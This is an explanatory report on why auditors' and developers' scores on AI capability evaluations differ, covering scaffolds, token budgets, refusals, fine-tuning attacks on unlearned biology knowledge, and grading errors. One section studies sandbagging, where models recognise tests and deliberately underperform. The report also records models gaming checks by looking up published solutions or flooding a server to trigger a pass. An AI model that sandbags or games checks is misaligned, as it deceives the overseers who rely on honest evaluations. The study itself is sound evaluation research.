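| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50%. It then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and every attempt failed. Together with the 32 earlier attempts, that makes 132 failures per problem, which rules out only success rates above about 2.2%. Epoch AI notes that if a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem.

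Developers report best-of-*k* figures for security tests too. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering compiled programs. If the attempts were independent, the success rate on one attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%, so an auditor's score of 75% from running each task once would be consistent with OpenAI's result.

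Whether to measure success over one attempt or many depends on the attacker. If a failed break-in alerts the hospital's staff, the single-attempt rate matters most. The rate over many attempts matters more if the attackers can practise on a copy of the network or attack fifty hospitals. The company should therefore state whether its 50% threshold applies to runs or networks, since the same 400 transcripts show a success rate of 24% by run and 37.5% by network.

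An evaluator with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. Long hacking tasks are probably more like FrontierMath, because a run that stops after a few steps achieves nothing.

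### OpenAI's FrontierMath scores and Epoch AI's

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 and announced that the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. At the end of January 2025 OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini and claimed that, with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. OpenAI called the o3-mini figures provisional. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and holds most of the problems.

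Epoch AI ran the public version of o3-mini with its own scaffold and got 11%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI also tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April, and got about 10%. In both cases, a neutral party's rerun produced less than half of the developer's headline score.

In a comment on o3-mini quoted in the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better internal scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods." Epoch AI raised the same three possibilities for o3, and others added a fourth, that the released o3 was not the model OpenAI had demonstrated.

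The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap between o3's two scores. OpenAI's 25% probably came from an earlier set of 180 problems, or about 45 solved, and Epoch AI's 10% came from a set of 290, or about 29 solved. If the larger set included all 180 earlier problems, and all 29 that the released o3 solved were among them, it would have solved only 16% of the earlier set.

A change of model is a well-supported explanation for o3's lower score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December preview on its own puzzles, found the released model clearly weaker. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

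For o3-mini, the best evidence points to computing power. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, commented under the FrontierMath post that OpenAI's results came from much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to find and correct its mistakes. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries, against 32% with the Python tool, so the setup mattered a great deal even in the company's own tests. Outsiders had neither the scaffold nor the longer reasoning, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

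Epoch AI's scores therefore did not refute OpenAI's. They showed customers that they should expect much lower scores than the headline figures when using the released models normally. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know the higher figure, which Epoch AI had no means of checking.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner case because the same neutral party ran the same model both ways. A model playing one of its games gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number that ordinary people needed.

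OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

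ARC Prize now runs two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, including preserved reasoning and compaction. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
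|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. An evaluator who took a low score on an expensive run as the model's ceiling would have greatly underestimated the model here.

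ARC Prize uses the two columns for different purposes. The first compares models under identical conditions, and the second shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. The two are easy to confuse. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

Even the best score depended on the settings chosen. OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% and the live page gave 99.99%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). ARC Prize's table lists both 98.6% (maximum effort) and 99.9% (high effort), so OpenAI may have switched to the better row. A company spokesperson said adjustments between draft and final versions were normal. Other figures in the announcement also changed. On one test, the score for Anthropic's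 Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and had risen to 83% by the next day.

### Why mathematics and puzzle scores are relevant

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are useful here because developers publish high scores on them, neutral organisations can run them, and the answers are easy to grade. A gap between two results is therefore visible and hard to attribute to grading. Neither test measures dangerous capabilities, but the tests that do are mostly private, and outsiders rarely see two results for the same model.

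A model attacking a network has to remember what it learned fifty commands earlier, just as a model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has to remember the rules it worked out. A harness that discards this knowledge would lower both scores. AISI's cyber results show directly that the computing budget also changes scores on dangerous capability evaluations.

However, the size of the effect does not carry over to every kind of test. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding, hacking and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is missing or slow. Scores on a written biology test, where the model has no laboratory to try its answers in, may rise much less with a larger computing budget.

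### Why an auditor's lower score settles little

Auditors usually elicit less capability from a model than its developer could, partly because they have less time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that short access and little information about a model make evaluators more likely to miss its capabilities. Auditors may also not know which settings the model was trained to work with. OpenAI writes that generic harnesses lowered its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 and at least one earlier public benchmark by dropping reasoning messages.

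Experienced evaluators also make mistakes with settings. Epoch AI meant to run its 32 rounds of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software ran them at medium. Epoch found and disclosed the error, but an auditor with three days before a release might miss it.

A single test is fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 400 runs on the company's forty networks would cost roughly $4,000. Trying many setups gets expensive. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $360,000 in total.

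A score obtained fairly, whether by the company or an auditor, is a lower bound on the most the model can do. If the company gets 24% and an auditor gets 15%, the best bound is still 24%, and the auditor's result adds little beyond showing that her setup was worse. An auditor who confirms a low score with a weak setup can even do harm if readers treat the two low scores as twice the evidence that the model lacks the capability.

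### A developer's reasons to elicit weakly

In the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 cases, the developer wanted a high score and worked hard to get one. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer has an incentive to score low. A company that can triple a result by changing two settings can also leave them unchanged when a low result suits it. Its engineers can produce a low score without lying or even intending to do badly, by using a standard scaffold and a modest budget and trying nothing further.

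Developers don't always report only the lower score. OpenAI published o3-mini's 61% with the internal scaffold next to the 39% with the public one. But an outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether the developer tried hard to get a higher one. Under-elicitation by the company and by the auditor both lower the reported scores, so the errors don't cancel out. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore weakest when the developer has little incentive to elicit that capability and the auditor has little opportunity to do so.

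### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the company and the auditor to use the same open software with the same settings, so that neither can blame the scaffold if a rerun gives a different score. But McFadyen and colleagues, who used one simple scaffold for their main experiment, treat their results as a conservative lower bound, and Sol's 13.3% shows how low such a bound can be. It is better to report scores from a common harness and from the developer's own harness separately, as ARC Prize does. For dangerous capabilities, the score from the developer's harness deserves more weight, because criminals who use a product get the memory features that come with it.

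Stating the budget takes almost no effort. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of success "with 2.5M tokens per task" on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, and adds that this understates what frontier models can do. Readers then know to vary the token limit, but they don't know how much a larger limit would have changed the result.

A curve of score against budget shows part of this. McFadyen and colleagues record the token count at which each run first succeeds, then plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each count. One set of long runs yields the whole curve, so an auditor who has the transcripts and their token counts can recompute it without running the model. *Beyond Success Rate* does something similar by replaying finished runs under a lower spending cap. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which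 may not be true if the prompt includes the number of tokens left.

The end of the curve matters most, because if it has flattened, more tokens in the same setup probably won't help. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it falls below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview kept improving up to its limit of 100 million on the larger simulated networks. Even the highest scores on these tests are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that the range of tasks a model can do has stopped growing, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. A flat curve doesn't show how a model would score with a different scaffold. For example,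 Astra's score in the Standard harness would have looked close to its ceiling to anyone who varied only the top reasoning settings.

Publishing the elicitation protocol lets others look for what the evaluator missed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the one-million-token limit, the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens), the time limit for each Python call and the software library versions. It also links to the code and keeps a log of changes. A similar log would have made the shifting figures in OpenAI's announcement easier to follow. The problems stay private, apart from twelve examples, and a company could likewise publish the protocol for its hacking test without revealing the test networks. It might reasonably share its best attack scaffold only with auditors, since the scaffold could help an attacker.

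The European Commission's Code of Practice also sets requirements for elicitation, but a developer can document a weak effort as thoroughly as a strong one. The most informative record would list every setup the developer tried, including the ones it abandoned, with their scores. If the company in the example had tried limits of 200, 400 and 600 commands and got 24%, 25% and 25%, an auditor with little time could work on the scaffold instead of the limit. If it had tried only 200, she would know to test higher limits first.

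## Which version of the model was tested, and whether it could be fine-tuned

In the comparisons so far, we assumed that the auditor tested the same model as the company. That is hard to arrange because a product name such as GPT-5 covers many models, and outsiders usually get access only to the one the company sells.

### One name, many models

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it further to hold a conversation, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way, and outside testers often get one before the final version exists. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI planned to let anyone download. They warn that their numbers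 are not exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the released version.

Some developers also prepare a helpful-only model, which answers any request, to measure capability without refusals. This may take extra work, because companies often teach a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, and so must build a version without refusals separately (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*).

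The product on sale may also include classifiers, separate programs that read requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. The same model can therefore score differently with the classifiers on or off.

Companies use imprecise labels for the versions they test. According to Bowen and colleagues, Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without saying how often it refused, and Meta described tests of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" in which the model still refused some requests. To reproduce a score, an auditor needs to know the exact checkpoint, how the developer had trained it to refuse, and which classifiers were running during the test.

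### How refusals lower a score

A test that only checks for correct answers counts a refusal as a failure. One of OpenAI's tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts. An outsider who ran this test on the released model would also get 0, but that score doesn't measure how much the model knows.

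Leaving out the refused runs doesn't give a reliable score. Suppose the auditor in the ransomware example has only the public product, which refuses in 200 of her 400 runs and passes 48 of the rest. It scores 12% if she counts refusals as failures and 24% if she drops them. The 24% is right only if the model would have done equally well in the runs it refused, but it may have refused exactly when an attack was going well and began to look like a crime. If all 200 refused runs would have succeeded, the model would have scored 62% without refusing. Her data are consistent with anything from 12% to 62%, a range that includes the company's threshold of 50%.

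Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results both before and after safeguards, because the two answer different questions. The score before safeguards estimates what an attacker could do by getting round them or stealing the model. The score after safeguards shows how well the protections work, but only against the attacks that someone has tried. They set out what follows from each combination:

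| | The safeguarded model refuses reliably | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability before safeguards** | Probably safe to sell, and even to release for download | Possibly safe to sell, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability before safeguards** | Possibly safe to sell with restrictions, but not to release for download | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

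An outsider who has only the public product can find the right column but not the row.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the published reports in early 2025, few companies gave results for both safeguarded and low-refusal versions of a model. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune versions of that model, and fine-tuning makes safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic reported only low-refusal results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3. Independent evaluators mostly tested the safeguarded versions.

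Access has improved since then for some evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside organisations testing cyber and biological capabilities before GPT-5's release had access to versions with and without safety mitigations. Under Charnock and colleagues' classification, an evaluator who sends prompts to a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off still has black-box access, because the model's internals are not exposed.

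OpenAI's contract with an evaluator may limit what the evaluator can publish. In the excerpts that OpenAI printed, confidential information includes the output of any model version or snapshot that the public can't use, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish that output. OpenAI never releases its helpful-only models, so the restriction covers their output, which is the best evidence of capability.

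### Updates and retired models

A company can also change the model behind a product name without telling anyone. If the auditor reran the forty practice networks every month and the score rose from 25% to 31%, the rise probably wouldn't be due to chance. But she couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model, its classifiers or the software that runs it. AISI recommends retesting after any significant change to a system, which outsiders can do only if they know about the change. Such changes include a model update, a new tool like web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a new option for customers to fine-tune the model.

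An auditor cannot rerun an evaluation once the company retires the model. If the company kept the transcripts, she can still recompute the score or review the method. Testing the model's successor only gives her information about the successor. Stable access to the old version keeps reruns possible, and Charnock and colleagues add that such access makes it harder for a developer to publish only its most favourable runs.

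A company that saves every helpful-only model so that auditors can rerun its tests also has a larger number of dangerous models to protect from theft. Bowen and colleagues warn that the theft of a model without safeguards is a particular risk for organisations that keep such versions for research.

### Fine-tuning as a test of what a model could do

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of data. Evaluators use it to look for capabilities that prompts fail to bring out. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and alter the model, so an attacker who has them can fine-tune it for the same purpose.

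*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning and other changes to a model's internals with attacks that use only prompts. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. With checkpoints from each method, they had 65 models to attack.

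Five of the eleven attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six altered the model itself, by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or changing the activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The researchers measured success with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for the original model and four of the methods:

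| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who tried only prompts on the second model would report 38%, barely half of what fine-tuning recovered. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most robust, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

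The fine-tuning used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is too little training to teach a model biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the model.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried a private prompt attack that the researchers running the other experiments hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. Evaluators can therefore learn something from fine-tuning a model even if attackers can only prompt it.

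Access to activations also helped the researchers predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. Attacks that changed activations tended to work on the same models as prompt attacks did. Adding information from attacks on the models' internals raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

All 65 models came from one small model, and Che and colleagues caution that others may behave differently. The original model had also shown the knowledge before it was hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied a similar case, in which models show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. A few good worked examples often brought the skill back without the password. Without examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often worked but was less reliable. Neither study shows how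 much fine-tuning would add to a skill that a model only partly has, such as planning a long attack.

Fine-tuning can also give a model new abilities, which evaluators may struggle to tell from abilities it already had. The difference hardly matters for an open-weight model, because an attacker can add new abilities or uncover existing ones. If people can use a model only through a company's website, a score that depends on new training may overstate the danger, unless the company sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights.

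### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. Once people had downloaded them, the company could not add safeguards or withdraw access. It therefore had to ask whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability, the threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

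Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker might, using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked, to answer several sets of expert questions, and to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

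The biology training raised scores on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High capability level. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

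The hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. They thought most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

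OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests at least one of them came close, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. It acknowledges that it underestimated the rival models by not fine-tuning them. Doing so would probably make the risk added by gpt-oss look even smaller. But the comparison covers only the difference between models, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

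### What the reviewers saw and what they changed

OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning. It said that few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for the work, and that a method review would be more useful. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method.

METR (2025) reports that it received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, after the same kind of fine-tuning. These first materials included no transcripts from gpt-oss itself. The reviewers could ask the researchers questions in a one-hour meeting. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

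The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of its 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

The review changed the tests. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, a decision about High capability might depend on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, wrote a new troubleshooting test with questions the model could not have found online, and reported how much of the model's failure was due to refusals.

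METR couldn't check the threshold for calling a model High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

How the fine-tuned model compared with human experts depended on the test and the baseline. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%). It fell short of the experts on both protocol tests. The 54% baseline on ProtocolQA is described as an 80th-percentile expert's score in the paper, but as the expert consensus in the model card. A reader can't work out how close the model came to High without knowing which baselines count towards it.

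Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI had trained the model as hard as an attacker would. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model independently, with its own benchmarks and manual probing, and also placed it below o3. This supports OpenAI's claim about the model it built, but better fine-tuning might have produced a more dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. They did not try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a comparison with o4-mini suggested that this might not bring quick gains. OpenAI sensibly kept the fine-tuned weights private, since the model was trained to help with weapons, but this means that nobody else can reproduce the scores.

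METR's account of the review also needed OpenAI's approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft.

OpenAI had the usual incentive to get a low score, but it deserves credit for fine-tuning at all. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported pre-release tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering with the models.

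### What outsiders have done with open-weight models

An auditor doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model. She can download gpt-oss-120b, remove its refusals and fine-tune it, and her copy will not change or disappear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that estimating the worst case for such models requires testing them under malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did.

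Outsiders have done this kind of fine-tuning on a smaller scale. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. This improved the model's predictions of the effects of mutations, although they still matched the real effects only modestly. The researchers take this as a sign that filtering a biology model's training data is a weak safeguard. They used only data and code that were already public, so other laboratories can repeat the work.

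The Singapore Consensus cites more encouraging evidence for language models, from an experiment in which removing texts about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as safeguards added after training did. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, so anyone can rerun their attacks.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and tests so that researchers who fine-tune open-weight models can compare results. After each attack, it measures how readily the model answers harmful requests and how well it does on a general knowledge test. The knowledge test matters because careless fine-tuning can leave a model that answers harmful requests but is too damaged to be useful. Neither test measures whether the model can plan a real-world attack, so dangerous capability tests are still needed.

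Some testers use open weights without fine-tuning. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on a simulated company network. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had reached step 11, and leading American models averaged 28.5. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test on the same weights if the agencies that ran it shared the simulated network.

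An audit of an open-weight model can still compare setups that differ in more than one way. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through the developer's own service, with its filter on and the model reasoning before it answered, and from the downloaded weights, with no filter and no reasoning. Because both the filter and the reasoning changed, the results don't isolate the filter's effect.

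None of these efforts repeats OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss. Outsiders are free to repeat it, but they would need a budget like the one OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The checks described so far assume that the model does its best with the setup it gets. A model might instead recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbags only during tests needs something like evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from real use.

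Sandbagging could lead two evaluators to agree on the wrong score. If the company and the auditor get 24% and 25% with different tasks and scaffolds, their agreement is normally reassuring, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes. But a model that recognised both tests could have held back in both. A helpful-only model could also do this.

Models seem to notice tests more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. He also found that models behaved worse when researchers removed this awareness. These results mostly concern behavior and don't show that models hide dangerous skills. Some of the models searched for the program that would grade them, which would more likely raise a score than lower it.

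*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators could catch a model that underperforms. One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team could give any of the five odd behaviours, such as switching languages, to raise false alarms. A second team had to identify the models that were underperforming.

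The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three normal models as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would on average.

Fine-tuning worked much better for recovering the hidden skill than for identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct answer to a question from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the normal models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do.

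The training example had to come from a test on which the model was sandbagging, whereas the 2024 study of password-locked models had often succeeded with examples from a narrow subject. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help.

The result has limits. Taylor and colleagues directly trained the models to underperform, and a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier or harder to expose. Their tests had clear right answers, unlike a long network attack. The training examples came from a stronger model, and human experts may have to write them when a developer tests its most capable model.

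Today's models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that tried to sandbag, and some of the GPT-5 assessors could read the model's reasoning to check for this. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access as well. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, simple detectors trained on activations flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But the detectors also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team found the detectors' results hard to trust.

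## How transcripts are graded, and errors in the tasks

Even with the right model and a good setup, an auditor can't score the transcripts until someone decides what counts as a pass. In the ransomware example, a short program made that decision by comparing strings. Other tests are graded by a second language model or a human expert. All of them need rules for runs that crash, stop early, or succeed in an unintended way.

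Suppose the auditor reads the company's 400 transcripts closely. Besides the twelve correct strings that the program rejected for their quotation marks, she finds 40 failures in which the practice network crashed, and 16 passes in which the model read the secret string from a file that an engineer had left lying around. Her score depends on what she does with them:

| Grading rule | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
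|---|---|---|---|
| The company's program | 96 | 400 | 24% |
| Accept strings in quotation marks | 108 | 400 | 27% |
| Leave out the crashed runs | 96 | 360 | 27% |
| Count the leaked strings as failures | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| Accept quotation marks, leave out crashes, keep the leaked strings | 108 | 360 | 30% |

The model's actions were the same in every row. The lowest and highest scores differ by ten points, far more than chance would produce in a rerun on the same networks, where the standard error was 1.2 points.

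### Automatic checks

A program that compares strings or runs software tests is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, so evaluators use one wherever the answer is definite. But it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), people read all 153 transcripts from an AI data analysis system and judged 72 of the answers correct. A strict automatic grader that used rules of thumb to find the answer credited only 26% of those 72, or about 19. A better method of finding the answer raised this to 86%, and a lenient grader credited 97%.

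Sometimes the check never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on shared tests. In one test, the model changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it with two scaffolds, one written for this test and one general-purpose. The general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower.

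The grading program compared the reservations database with the correct one only when the conversation formally ended. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, and the software recorded a zero. The program therefore checked 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general one's. When Liu graded the rest, without running any model, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap between the two scaffolds disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the database was supposed to stay unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in all 23 newly credited conversations the model had made the required change.

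Automatic checks also pass runs that they shouldn't. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found such cases in its own records. In one task from CVE-Bench, a set of exercises in exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to send a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead. The server stopped responding, so the check recorded a pass, but the result is poor evidence that the model can exploit that flaw. CAISI also found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench hacking challenge by looking up a published solution online, and one in which o3 did the same.

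### Model graders and human graders

Evaluators can't use string matching to grade a model's explanation of how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Instead, they write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and give it to human experts or, more cheaply, to another language model.

The choice of grader can determine whether a model passes a threshold. When *Benchmark Factory* (2026) replaced its grader, GPT-5.5, with a model from a different company, the systems kept the same ranking but scored about 11.5 points higher. With a shift of that size, a model at 42% would pass a 50% threshold even if its performance had not changed. *Benchmark Factory* therefore recommends keeping the grader fixed and resetting thresholds whenever the grader changes.

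*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 500 stored answers, which contained about 1,190 separate points to grade. The original grader was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5, given the same instructions, agreed with it on 86% of the points, but changed 129 fails to passes and only 20 passes to fails, which raised the overall pass rate by about 9 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini changed 195 fails to passes and 16 passes to fails, which raised the pass rate by about 15 percentage points.

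To judge whether 86% is good, an auditor has to allow for luck. If nearly every answer is bad, two careless graders who fail almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate. Suppose an expert and a model grade the same 200 answers:

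| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes** | 30 | 15 |
| **Model fails** | 5 | 150 |

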